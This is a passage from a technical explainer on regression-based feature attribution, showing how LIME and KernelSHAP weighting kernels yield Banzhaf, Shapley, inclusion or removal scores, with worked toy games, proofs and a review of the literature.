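| near 1 | 22 | 20 | 12 | −30 | 24 |

The scores approach the inclusion contributions as p goes to 0 and the removal contributions as p goes to 1. At p = 0, all the weight is on the empty coalition and the fit does not determine the coefficients. For small positive p, a coalition of s players has a weight of roughly p^s, so pairs and larger coalitions have little weight compared with single players. The fit then depends mainly on the empty coalition and the d single players, which supply d + 1 values for d + 1 unknowns, so the model can match them exactly. The same argument applies near p = 1 to the full coalition and the d coalitions with one player missing.

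An exact match leaves no errors to trade off, so the relative weights of these d + 1 coalitions make no difference. That is why the simpler kernels of Covert and colleagues, which give these coalitions weight 1 and all others weight 0, return the same two scores. (Their appendix attaches occlusion to the inclusion kernel, contradicting their main text, which correctly pairs it with removal.)

Marichal and Mathonet also relate the coefficients to the expected value of u, which is a polynomial in the players' probabilities of joining. Game theorists call this polynomial the multilinear extension, and b_i is its slope with respect to player i's probability. The fitted additive model is the polynomial's tangent plane at the chosen p. The product kernel therefore produces a local linear approximation, as LIME is meant to, but around a masking rate instead of the original input. At p = 0.9 with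 thirty superpixels, the average coalition keeps 27 of them, which is much closer to the original than the 15 kept under equal weights.

Uncorrelated columns also make the quality of the fit easy to measure. Marichal and Mathonet's formula gives the share of the variance of u that the additive model explains as the sum of p(1−p)b_i² over the players, divided by that variance. For the bicycle game under equal weights, the variance is 59 and the three terms are 25 for the wheels, 16 for the frame and 2.25 for the saddle. The model therefore explains about 73% of the variance, and the wheels account for more than half of that.

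If the players' probabilities differ, the kernel no longer depends on coalition size alone, but the coefficients are still expected marginal contributions. If the frame is shown with probability p_2 and the saddle with probability p_3, the wheels get 4 + 6p_2 + 12p_2p_3. This score does not depend on the probability of showing the wheels, so masking a part more often affects only the scores of the other parts.

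Averaging the fitted coefficients over unknown probabilities gives Banzhaf or Shapley values, depending on how the probabilities are drawn. If each player's probability is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the wheels' average coefficient is 4 + 6/2 + 12/4 = 10, their Banzhaf value. If all players share one probability drawn uniformly from the same range, the average is 4 + 6/2 + 12/3 = 11, their Shapley value. Marichal and Mathonet show that both results hold for every game. Averaging the product kernels over p first and then fitting once does not generally give the Shapley values. In the bicycle game, it gives 10.6, 8.6 and 3.6 instead of 11, 9 and 4.

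### Who proved what

Covert and colleagues credit Hammer and Holzman with the result for equal weights and add their own proof. They take the Banzhaf values and the matching intercept as a candidate solution and check that every derivative of the squared error is zero there. In *Kernel Banzhaf*, Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) introduce a method for estimating Banzhaf values by regression on a sample of coalitions. They write, however, that Hammer and Holzman's regression recovers the values only for binary monotone games. In these games, every coalition either wins or loses, and adding members never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. They also say they know of no earlier work on their own regression, which codes presence as +½ and absence as −½ and has no intercept.

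Hammer and Holzman's theorem covers every pseudo-Boolean function, which in their usage means any real-valued function of on/off variables. Restricting it to binary monotone games is a misreading, because those games enter only in a corollary about the Banzhaf power index. The same section then extends the index to other games using the same average of marginal contributions, but rescales the results to sum to the value of the full coalition. Faigle and Grabisch also report that the unconstrained fit with equal weights yields the Banzhaf value, without limiting the claim to binary games.

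Liu and colleagues can claim at most a new formulation of the regression, because dropping the intercept from a centred fit cannot change the coefficients. Their solution is the formula that Marichal and Mathonet gave for the Banzhaf index in 2010, which sums u over the coalitions with i, subtracts its sum over those without i, and divides by 2^(d−1). The four formulations differ mainly in coding and method of proof.

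| Work | Coding of absence and presence | Constant term | Kernel | Method of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer and Holzman | 0 and 1 | fitted | equal weights | matches the mean of u with and without each player |
| Marichal and Mathonet | centred at p and rescaled | fitted | product kernel | projects u onto uncorrelated functions |
| Covert and colleagues | 0 and 1 | fitted | equal weights | checks that the derivatives are zero |
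| Liu and colleagues | −½ and +½ | none | equal weights | solves the normal equations, whose matrix is diagonal |

Liu and colleagues mention one other regression, which recovers the Banzhaf values only up to an unknown common shift, and they consider it unclear how to estimate that shift efficiently. The exact fit with an intercept has no such shift when the empty and full coalitions have the same weight as the others.

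Hammer and Holzman also studied the fit that must match u exactly on the empty and full coalitions. Like other constraints on the sum, this one changes every score by the same amount and breaks the dummy property, which they call a serious drawback. When they add a sixth variable with no effect to a five-variable example, the new variable gets a score of −1/12.

For binary functions, the mathematics predates Hammer and Holzman's paper and comes from electrical engineering. They credit a 1961 article by R. P. Coleman on switching circuits with a formula for the coefficients of the best linear approximation. In 1965 Kaplan and Winder identified these coefficients with the Chow parameters, which are used to describe switching functions. They consider that observation essentially equivalent to their own corollary. Coleman's formula appeared four years before John Banzhaf's 1965 article on weighted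 voting, which Hammer and Holzman cite for the power index.

The product kernel also has forerunners. *Approximating Pseudo-Boolean Functions on Non-Uniform Domains* considers the approximation problem when the on/off combinations have unequal probabilities. Marichal and Mathonet base their derivation on uncorrelated functions, which they credit to Ding and colleagues along with the solution for players who join independently. Their own contribution was to treat the resulting coefficients as a power index and identify them as expected marginal contributions.

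### RISE and the mean when included

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, explain image classifiers using random masks, without fitting a regression. They define a pixel's importance as the model's expected output when that pixel is visible. To estimate it, they multiply each random mask by the model's output on the masked image, add up the results, and divide by the number of masks times the average mask value.

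Covert and colleagues point out that this score is only the first half of a Banzhaf value. It uses the mean of u over the coalitions that contain i and does not subtract the mean over those that don't. Still, the two scores are closely related when each part is switched on independently with probability p. The overall mean of u is p times the mean with i plus (1−p) times the mean without i, and rearranging gives

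mean of u with i = (mean of u) + (1−p) × b_i

where b_i is the product-kernel coefficient. For p = ½, the score is the overall mean plus half the Banzhaf value. The bicycle game gives 6 + 5 = 11 for the wheels, 6 + 4 = 10 for the frame and 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 for the saddle.

The ranking is therefore the same as for the Banzhaf values, but the numbers are harder to interpret. A part that never affects the output gets 6 instead of zero, and adding a constant to u raises every score. The saddle appears to be worth about two thirds as much as the wheels, although its Banzhaf value is less than a third of theirs.

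Petsiuk and colleagues' evaluation could not have detected this difference because, like Panda and colleagues' inclusion AUC, it depends only on the order of the scores. The evaluation's deletion and insertion tests remove or add pixels in order of importance and track the predicted probability. Its third test, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a human-drawn box around the object.

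The exact relation to Banzhaf values does not hold for the masks that RISE uses in practice. Masking pixels independently would require too many samples, and Petsiuk and colleagues worry that small pixel changes could cause large swings in the output. They therefore draw a coarse grid of on/off cells, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it at random. Neighbouring pixels then tend to be visible together, so their columns are correlated. A regression on all the pixels might be able to separate their effects, but RISE scores each pixel on its own, so an irrelevant pixel next to an important one gets some of its neighbour's credit.

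## The kernel that yields Shapley values

The regression returns Shapley values if it has no penalty Ω and uses the weighting kernel

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

This is the Shapley kernel. The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, and the convention is to read the result as an infinite weight. Any error on those two coalitions would make the weighted sum of squares infinite, so the additive model has to match both exactly. Its estimate for the empty coalition is the intercept alone, and its estimate for the full coalition is the intercept plus all the coefficients. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, therefore write the problem as a fit to the other 2^d − 2 coalitions under two constraints:

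b_0 = u(∅)

b_1 + … + b_d = u(D) − u(∅)

The second constraint is the efficiency property, so this fit is efficient by construction.

Lundberg and Lee suggest avoiding the infinite weights by using the constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns. In the bicycle game, b_0 is 0 and b_3 is 24 − b_1 − b_2. That leaves two unknowns and six coalitions, which all have weight 1/3:

| Visible parts | u | Estimate |
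|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | b_1 |
| 2 | 2 | b_2 |
| 3 | 0 | 24 − b_1 − b_2 |
| 1, 2 | 12 | b_1 + b_2 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 24 − b_2 |
| 2, 3 | 2 | 24 − b_1 |

Setting the two derivatives of the squared error to zero gives 4b_1 + 2b_2 = 62 and 2b_1 + 4b_2 = 58. The solution is b_1 = 11 and b_2 = 9, which leaves 4 for b_3, and these three coefficients are the Shapley values.

The fitted model is exact for the grey image and the full photograph, but it overestimates every other coalition by 4 to 11 points. For the wheels and saddle together, it estimates 15 when the true value is 4. Its squared errors total 420 over the eight coalitions, compared with 126 for the Banzhaf fit. The Shapley coefficients divide the 24 points among the parts, but they poorly predict what the classifier returns when only some parts are visible.

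### The proof

The recipe for semivalues says that the regression returns the correct differences between players if π(s) is proportional to p_(s−1) + p_s, where p_s is the semivalue's weight on joining a coalition of size s. For the Shapley value, p_s is s! (d − s − 1)! / d!, so

p_(s−1) + p_s = [(s−1)! (d−s)! + s! (d−s−1)!] / d! = (s−1)! (d−s−1)! / (d−1)!

The last step factors out (s−1)! (d−s−1)!, which leaves (d − s) + s = d in the brackets. Expanding the binomial coefficient in the Shapley kernel gives the same expression multiplied by (d − 1)/d. This multiplier is the same for every coalition size s, so the fit returns exactly the Shapley differences between players.

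The constraint sets the sum of the coefficients to u(D) − u(∅), and the Shapley values have the same sum because they are efficient. Two lists of d numbers with the same pairwise differences and the same sum are identical, so the coefficients are the Shapley values.

The kernel also has a simpler form:

π(s) = 1 / [d × C(d−2, s−1)]

Here C(d−2, s−1) is the number of coalitions of size s that contain player i but not player j. Dividing by this number gives every size from 1 to d − 1 the same total influence on the comparison between i and j.

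This leads to an explicit formula for the scores. Zhang and colleagues restate a general solution by Ruiz and his co-authors, which for the Shapley weights becomes

b_i = (1/d) × [u(D) − u(∅) + Σ (mean of u with i − mean of u without i)]

The sum runs over sizes s from 1 to d − 1, and both means are over coalitions of size s. For the wheels, the difference between the means is 4 − 1 = 3 for single parts and 8 − 2 = 6 for pairs, so the score is (24 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 11.

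Lundberg and Lee offer an intuition for why a regression can produce Shapley values. The Shapley formula is a difference of means, and a mean is the best least-squares estimate of a set of numbers. The formula above takes this difference separately at each coalition size, then averages the results with equal weight on each size. The Banzhaf value is a single difference of means across all coalitions, so the sizes with the most coalitions have the most influence.

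By Kobayashi's result, if the weights depend only on coalition size, only multiples of this kernel give the Shapley value under the sum constraint. The factor d − 1 in the numerator only scales the weights so that those of the d single-player coalitions add up to 1.

### One coalition and a whole size

The kernel gives the weight of one coalition. Multiplying it by the number of coalitions of size s gives the total weight of all coalitions of that size, (d − 1) / [s(d − s)].

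| Players | Weight of | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | one coalition | 1/3 | 1/3 | | |
| 3 | the whole size | 1 | 1 | | |
| 4 | one coalition | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | |
| 4 | the whole size | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | |
| 5 | one coalition | 1/5 | 1/15 | 1/15 | 1/5 |
| 5 | the whole size | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

With four or more players, both weights are highest at the extremes. A coalition helps distinguish player i from player j only if it contains exactly one of them. Very small coalitions usually contain neither, and very large ones usually contain both. The share of coalitions of size s that contain exactly one is 2s(d − s) / [d(d − 1)]. With thirty superpixels, this is 1 in 15 at size 1 and about 52% at size 15. To give all sizes the same influence on the comparison, the kernel makes the total weight of each size inversely proportional to this share. Size 1 therefore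 has nearly eight times the total weight of size 15.

The weight of a single coalition varies far more than the total weight for each size, because the totals for the extreme sizes are also divided among fewer coalitions. There are 30 coalitions with one superpixel and about 155 million with fifteen. An image that shows one superpixel therefore gets about 40 million times the weight of an image that shows fifteen. Coalitions with 10 to 20 superpixels make up about 96% of all coalitions but get only 19% of the kernel's finite weight.

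The kernel is also symmetric, giving a coalition and its complement the same weight. Lundberg and Lee plot it for fifteen inputs and emphasise how much it differs from earlier kernels. LIME's kernel was meant to favour inputs close to the original. The Shapley kernel gives an image with only one visible superpixel the same weight as an image with one superpixel missing, so the fit is no longer local in LIME's sense.

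### Three players and four

With three players, the Shapley and Banzhaf fits both weight sizes 1 and 2 equally, so the scores differ only by a constant. Comparing the sums of the two fits gives the constant in terms of the size averages:

Shapley value − Banzhaf value = [ū(3) − ū(0) − 3 × (ū(2) − ū(1))] / 12

In the bicycle game, this constant is (24 − 3 × 4) / 12 = 1 for every part. The constant is zero when the step from size 1 to size 2 is a third of the total rise.

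With four players, the two scores can rank the players differently. In one such game, player 1 earns 3 alone, and the pair earns 3 when player 1 joins player 3 or player 4. Player 2 earns 0 alone, but any pair that includes player 2 earns 5. Every coalition of three or four players earns 5, and all other coalitions earn 0.

Player 1 is 3 points better than player 2 alone, 2 points worse alongside player 3, 2 points worse alongside player 4, and equally good when both are present. The Shapley kernel weights sizes 1, 2 and 3 in the ratio 2 : 1 : 2, so

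b_1 − b_2 = (2 × 3 − 2 − 2 + 2 × 0) / (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 1/3

Equal weights give (3 − 2 − 2 + 0) / 4 = −1/4. Player 1 therefore ranks first by Shapley value (about 2.08 against 1.75), while player 2 ranks first by Banzhaf value (2.625 against 2.375).

Confusing the two kinds of weight gives a wrong result in the same game. If each coalition gets the weight 1 / [s(d − s)], which is proportional to the total for its size, the ratio becomes 4 : 3 : 4 and the difference becomes (12 − 6 − 6 + 0) / 14 = 0. Players 1 and 2 then tie, although their Shapley values differ and so do their Banzhaf values.

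### What happens without the constraints

In a game with three players that pays 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise, the players are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The six coalitions of sizes 1 and 2 are all worth 0. An additive model fitted only to those six matches them exactly with an intercept of 0 and three coefficients of 0. It misses the entire payoff because the fit leaves out u(D), the value of the full coalition.

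Imposing just one of the two exact matches does not solve the problem:

| Coalitions matched exactly | Intercept | Each coefficient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| empty only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| full only | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| both | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

In the third row, the model matches the full coalition's payoff, but its intercept is free. It can reduce its errors on the middle coalitions by making the intercept negative, so the scores add up to almost twice the payoff.

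A large finite weight on the empty and full coalitions approximates the exact constraints. If each of these two has weight W and the others keep their weight of 1/3, each coefficient is 3W / (9W + 1), which is 0.3 for W = 1 and about 0.333 for W = 100. With W = 1/3, all eight coalitions have equal weight and each coefficient is 1/4, the Banzhaf value.

### Lundberg and Lee's theorem

*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) gave the kernel in its present form but did not mention the 1988 least-squares result by Charnes and his co-authors. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper cites that result in a footnote, where they say they discovered the parallel while preparing the manuscript.

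Lundberg and Lee added the link to LIME. They start with LIME's additive model and ask which coefficients satisfy three properties. Local accuracy requires the model to match the prediction for the full input. Missingness requires a score of zero for features absent from the original input. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, the feature's score does not fall. Using a 1985 result by Peyton Young, they conclude that only the Shapley values have all three properties. They then show that LIME's regression returns those values when the loss is squared error, the weights come from the Shapley kernel and the penalty Ω is zero.

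The three properties alone do not single out the Shapley values. Local accuracy requires only that b_0 and the coefficients add up to u(D). The removal scores of the bicycle game sum to 54, so with an intercept of −30 they meet this condition, as u(D) = 24. They also satisfy missingness and consistency. Requiring b_0 to equal u(∅) rules them out, and the regression enforces this requirement by giving the empty coalition infinite weight.

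Other scores also have all three properties. Suppose the players always join in the order 1, 2, 3, and each player's score is its marginal contribution on joining. This rule has the three properties in every game, and in the bicycle game its scores are 4, 8 and 12, which sum to 24. But in the game that pays only when all three players are present, the rule gives the whole payoff to player 3, although the players are interchangeable. Excluding such rules takes a further axiom, symmetry, which requires equal scores for players who contribute equally to every coalition. Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry as an axiom in 2016. In 2017 they called this axiom of Young's result redundant, but the fixed-order rule shows that the argument needs it. The regression satisfies symmetry because the Shapley kernel depends only on coalition size.

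The theorem sets the penalty Ω to zero, which is a substantial change to LIME. LIME includes Ω to keep explanations short, whereas the Shapley fit can give every feature a nonzero score. A different kernel cannot make up for an ordinary penalty. Suppose a game is additive, with coefficients 11, 9 and 4. These are its Shapley values, and they fit every coalition exactly. A ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, would still pull them towards 8 each, because equal coefficients have the smallest sum of squares for a total of 24. This happens with any finite weights on the middle coalitions.

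Lundberg and Lee claimed in 2016 that their three axioms uniquely determine the loss, the kernel and the penalty, except for changes that don't affect the solution. But the experiments in both papers estimate the scores with a debiased lasso, a penalised regression that corrects for the shrinkage its penalty causes. The theorem covers the unpenalised fit to all coalitions, so it does not by itself guarantee that these estimates are Shapley values.

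In the reviews that NIPS (2017) published for the conference paper, one reviewer called the supplement's proof of the kernel "incomplete and hastily written". The proof relied on a computer check for functions of up to ten inputs. The code compared the final scores for a specific model, but the reviewer had expected it to compare the coefficients that the regression and the Shapley formula apply to each u(S). Both methods are linear in the values of u, so matching coefficients would prove that they agree for every game with that number of players. The reviewer later wrote that the issues had been corrected.

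Matching the Shapley values on one model is weak evidence that a kernel yields them in general, as an example from Lundberg and Lee's user study shows. They told participants about three men who earned money according to the highest score among them. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, so they earned $5. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 3, 2 and 0, so a regression with equal weights would pass a test on this game even though it yields Banzhaf values.

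Participants in the study divided the credit in that story and in a second one about a sickness score, which was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more strongly with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. Fifty-two people gave the most common answer for the money, and 30 gave the most common answer for the sickness score. But the sickness score game has only two players, and Shapley and Banzhaf values are always equal for two players. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer the Shapley kernel to equal weights. The same reviewer objected that the examples favoured Shapley values.

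Lundberg and Lee (2016) addressed the choice of kernel more directly by comparing their estimates with LIME's for two decision trees. The sizes of the scores changed noticeably for a tree that used 3 of 100 features, and some effects changed direction for a tree that used all 10 of its features. They attribute the differences to the kernel, but they compared LIME's open-source implementation with their own debiased lasso, so differences in the penalty may also have contributed.

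For tabular data, LIME and KernelSHAP can also differ before the regression begins. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) describes their least-squares problems as very close, but notes that the weights differ and that KernelSHAP does not discretise the features. By default, LIME sorts numerical values into ranges and explains the prediction in terms of those ranges. With this default, replacing LIME's kernel with the Shapley kernel would give the Shapley values of a different game from the one KernelSHAP uses.

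In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) show how much the choice of game can matter even when the Shapley values are exact. Their example is a model that recommends a job applicant to a moving company only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. In their data, 90% of applicants are male and 50% good lifters. They explain the recommendation of a man who lifts well, for whom the model's output is 1.

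KernelSHAP replaces a missing feature with values from the data. The average output is then 0.5 with neither feature known, 0.5 with only the sex known and 0.9 with only the lifting ability known. With two features, the fit makes their scores differ by the same amount as the two single-feature averages, 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the constraint makes the scores sum to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Being male therefore scores 0.05 and lifting well scores 0.45, although the model treats the two features identically. IME, an earlier method based on Shapley values, draws missing features uniformly from their possible values. The average output is then 0.25 with neither feature known, 0.5 with either one known and 1 with both known, so each feature scores 0.375.

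## How each kernel divides interactions, and which fairness properties survive

For any given game, kernels can differ only in how they divide interactions between players. If u is additive, every unpenalised fit with a unique solution reproduces u exactly and returns the same coefficients, because there are no errors for the kernel to weight.

In other games, the coefficients of an unpenalised fit are still linear in the values of u, so we can split a game into simpler games, fit each one separately and add up the coefficients. The most useful split has one game for each group of players that produces something together.

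### Interaction dividends

The interaction dividend of a coalition T is what T earns beyond the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it:

δ(T) = u(T) − Σ δ(R), summed over every coalition R that is contained in T and smaller than T

The calculation starts from δ(∅) = u(∅) and works upwards. In the bicycle game, the wheels have a dividend of 4, the frame 2 and the saddle 0. The wheels and frame together score 12, which is 6 more than they score separately, so this pair has a dividend of 6. The other two pairs have none. The full photograph scores 24, and the smaller dividends account for 12 of that, which leaves 12 for the three parts together. With x_i equal to 1 when part i is visible and 0 otherwise, the whole game is

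u(S) = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + 6x_1x_2 + 12x_1x_2x_3

Every kernel assigns the additive term 4x_1 to the wheels and 2x_2 to the frame. The scores differ only in how they divide the interactions worth 6 and 12.

### What each member receives

In a game whose value is 1 when t particular players are all present and 0 otherwise, each of those players has a marginal contribution of 1 if the other t − 1 are already present and 0 otherwise. Each one's score is therefore the total weight that the semivalue puts on coalitions containing the other t − 1.

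- Under the Shapley value, a member earns the payoff when it joins last of the t, which happens in 1/t of all orders.
- Under the Banzhaf value, each of the other members is present in half of the coalitions, so all t − 1 are present in 1/2^(t−1) of them.
- The product kernel replaces ½ with p, so the share is p^(t−1).
- Removal looks only at the coalition of all other players, so every member gets the full payoff.
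- Inclusion looks only at the empty coalition, so for t of 2 or more nobody gets anything.

| Share of each member | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/512 |
| Shapley | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| Product kernel, p = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Removal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Applying these shares to the dividends that involve the wheels (4, 6 and 12) gives the wheels' earlier scores. Under removal, for example, the score is 4 + 6 + 12 = 22.

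The shares also show where efficiency fails. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices for explaining models, attributes the Banzhaf value's failure to its fixed weights. Under these weights, the members of a t-player interaction together receive t/2^(t−1) of its dividend. That is the whole dividend for a pair, three quarters for a triple and about 2% for a group of ten. The Banzhaf values are therefore efficient in any game without interactions of three or more players. In the bicycle game they add up to 21 instead of 24 because a quarter of the three-way dividend of 12 is not assigned to any player. Removal overcounts instead, because it counts a t-player dividend t times.

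Dividends can also be negative, which happens when players duplicate one another. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes a dataset in which any selection with at least one useful example is worth 100 and any other selection is worth nothing. With ten useful examples, each has an inclusion score of 100, a Shapley value of 10 and a removal score of 0. The Banzhaf value is only 100/512, or about 0.2, because a random half of the dataset almost always contains another useful example. Like removal, the Banzhaf value therefore gives duplicated features too little credit when the group is large.

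The average of p^(t−1) over all p from 0 to 1 is 1/t, so averaging the product-kernel scores over p gives the Shapley value. Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, trace this result to Guillermo Owen's 1972 work on the multilinear extension. They also restate a 1981 theorem by Dubey, Neyman and Weber on semivalues in the narrower sense, which leave everyone's score unchanged when a player who contributes nothing enters the game. By this theorem, every such semivalue is an average of product-kernel scores over some probability distribution for p.

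A member's share of a t-player interaction is then the average of p^(t−1), which is at least the (t−1)th power of the average of p. So any semivalue of this kind that gives each member of a pair one half must give each member of a triple at least a quarter. The Banzhaf value gives exactly a quarter, and it gives the smallest share of these semivalues for larger groups too.

### How the ranking can reverse

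Suppose a classifier rates how positive a restaurant review is. The word "delicious" adds 3.6 points whenever it is present. The words "worth", "every" and "penny" add 12 points only if all three are present. This is a four-player game with one individual dividend and one three-way dividend.

| Score | "delicious" | "worth", "every" and "penny", each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
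| Banzhaf | 3.6 | 3 | 12.6 |
| Shapley | 3.6 | 4 | 15.6 |
| Removal | 3.6 | 12 | 39.6 |

"Delicious" ranks first by Banzhaf value and last by Shapley value. Under the product kernel, each word of the phrase scores 12p², which exceeds the 3.6 for "delicious" once p passes about 0.55. Masks that keep half of the words rank "delicious" first, while masks that keep 60% rank it last. Both rankings describe the same classifier correctly, but they differ in how often the rest of the phrase is present when a word is scored.

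### Symmetry, additivity and marginalism

In an appendix, Covert and colleagues examine which properties of the Shapley value carry over to weighted least-squares fits in general. They assume that the weights are non-negative, that only the empty and full coalitions can have infinite weight, and that the kernel makes the solution unique. Three of the properties hold for every kernel that depends only on coalition size, if the fit has no penalty.

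Symmetry holds when the kernel treats all players alike. If two players contribute equally to every coalition, exchanging their coefficients leaves the total error unchanged, and since the best fit is unique, the coefficients must be equal. Symmetry can fail when the kernel treats players differently. For example, suppose a game pays 1 when players 1 and 2 are both present, and the kernel includes player 1 with probability 0.9 and player 2 with probability 0.5. Player 1 then scores 0.5 and player 2 scores 0.9, although their roles in the game are identical.

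Additivity requires the scores for the sum of two games to equal the sum of their scores. It follows from linearity and makes the division into dividends possible. It also means that if a system averages the outputs of two models, the explanation of the average is the average of the two explanations, as long as all three use the same parts and replacement rule.

Marginalism, as Covert and colleagues define it, requires two games to have the same scores if each player's marginal contributions are the same in both. This requirement is weak because two such games can differ only by a constant, which the intercept absorbs. A stricter version would make each player's score depend only on that player's own marginal contributions, and many kernels violate it, as the dummy property shows below.

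### Efficiency with finite weights

With two players, a weighted fit can be efficient even when the empty and full coalitions have finite weight, although Covert and colleagues state that efficiency requires infinite weight on both. For example, in a game worth 1 only when both players are present, a fit with equal weights on all four coalitions has coefficients of ½ and ½ and an intercept of −¼. It estimates −¼ for the empty coalition and ¾ for the full one. Both estimates are ¼ too low, so their difference is still correct and the scores add up to 1.

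Whether a kernel guarantees efficiency depends on the line fitted to the average game value at each coalition size, because the slope of that line times d, the number of players, is the sum of the coefficients. Each size influences the slope in proportion to its weight and its distance from the weighted mean size. Efficiency in every game requires the sum to depend only on the empty and full coalitions, so the sizes in between must have no influence. With two players, the only size in between is 1, and it has no influence if the empty and full coalitions have equal, finite weights, because the mean size is then exactly 1.

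With three or more players, there are at least two middle coalition sizes, and the mean size cannot equal both. So if every middle coalition has positive weight, at least one middle size affects the sum. This is still true when only one end has infinite weight, because the line must then pass through that end point, but every middle size can still change its slope. Covert and colleagues' statement is correct under these conditions.

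It also holds for kernels that distinguish between coalitions of the same size. With finite weights, the sum of the coefficients is a weighted total of the values u(S), where each u(S) is multiplied by π(S) × (c_0 + Σ c_i), summing over the players i in S. Efficiency requires the bracket to be zero for every one-player and two-player coalition. But c_0 + c_i = 0 and c_0 + c_i + c_j = 0 imply c_j = 0 for every player j, and therefore c_0 = 0. The coefficients would then always sum to zero, which is wrong even for additive games. The same reasoning rules out infinite weight on just one end.

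The condition on middle coalitions is necessary. If each coalition of size 0, 1, 2 and 3 in a three-player game has a weight of 1, 0, 1 and 2 respectively, the weighted mean size is 2, so the pairs don't affect the slope. Single players don't affect it either, because they have no weight. The fit is therefore efficient in every game, even though all the weights are finite. For the bicycle, it returns 12, 10 and 2, which add up to 24.

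### When an irrelevant player gets a score

Every kernel that yields a semivalue satisfies the dummy property, but Covert and colleagues note that arbitrary kernels need not.

Leaving out one coalition is enough to break the null-player property. In a three-player game that has value 1 when players 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise, player 3 never affects the value. Suppose the full coalition gets zero weight and all others are weighted equally. The average values for coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2 are then 0, 0 and 1/3, with total weights 1, 3 and 3. The line fitted to these averages has a slope of 5/24, so the three coefficients sum to 5/8. By the difference formula, the coefficients of players 1 and 2 are each ½ larger than player 3's. The solution is therefore 3/8 for players 1 and 2 and −1/8 for player 3.

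Player 3 gets a negative score because the only remaining coalition with a nonzero value contains only players 1 and 2. Among the seven coalitions in the fit, those with player 3 have an average value of 0, and those without have an average of ¼. An additive model cannot represent the interaction between players 1 and 2, so player 3's absence serves as a proxy for their being together.

| Weights π(0), π(1), π(2), π(3) | Players 1 and 2, each | Player 3 | Sum |
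|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 (inclusion) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (Banzhaf) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| ∞, 1, 1, ∞ (Shapley) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (removal) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3/8 | −1/8 | 5/8 |
| 1, 0, 1, 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |

The efficient kernel with finite weights, in the last row, distributes the payoff exactly, but only by charging player 3 for a third of it.

A 1977 theorem by Weber, which Li and Yu use in an appendix, shows that any score that is linear in u and gives zero to players who contribute nothing (the dummy property) must be a weighted sum of the player's own marginal contributions. So the coefficients of an unpenalised fit with the dummy property summarise what each player adds, whereas without that property some players' scores depend partly on interactions between other players.

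### Shares of a prediction

Covert and colleagues prefer the Shapley value because it divides the full coalition's value among the players while taking all their interactions into account. The strength of this argument depends on whether that total is meaningful. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) discuss scores for training examples, where u(S) is the accuracy of a model trained on the examples in S. They repeat Kwon and Zou's argument that efficiency is not essential there. Accuracy usually doesn't have to be divided among the examples, and many applications use only their ranking. For a single prediction, the total is the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the blank one. People who want to know how that difference came about have a reason to require efficiency, but those who want only the five most important words do not.

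Rescaling the Banzhaf values to add up to the right total is a poor substitute, because the scores would no longer be additive across games. The scaling factor would differ between games, at 24/21 in the bicycle game and 15.6/12.6 in the review.

### Merging players

The Banzhaf value has its own version of efficiency. If two players merge into one, the merged player's Banzhaf value equals the sum of their separate values. Covert and colleagues call this 2-efficiency and cite Nowak's 1997 derivation of the Banzhaf value from it. The property follows from the sharing table, because merging two members of a t-player interaction leaves t − 1 players and doubles each share, so the merged player gets as much as the two did before.

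If "every penny" in the restaurant review is treated as a single unit, two players share the 12 points, and each gets 6 under both Shapley and Banzhaf. As separate words, "every" and "penny" together get 3 + 3 = 6 points under Banzhaf but 4 + 4 = 8 under Shapley. So under Shapley, a phrase can gain credit merely because the software splits it into more pieces. This is a concern for images, where superpixel boundaries are somewhat arbitrary.

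But 2-efficiency preserves only the combined score of the two players that merge. The Banzhaf value of "worth" rises from 3 to 6 when the other two words become one unit. Merging all three words gives a score of 12, while their separate scores add up to 9. The Banzhaf value therefore also depends on how the software divides the input.

### Robustness to noise

The other main argument for the Banzhaf value concerns noise in u. Training a neural network involves random choices, so training twice on the same examples gives two different accuracies. Wang and Jia scored 20 CIFAR-10 images, five with wrong labels, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.856 for Banzhaf, but about 0.038 for Shapley and 0.001 for removal, whose rankings were almost unrelated from one run to the next.

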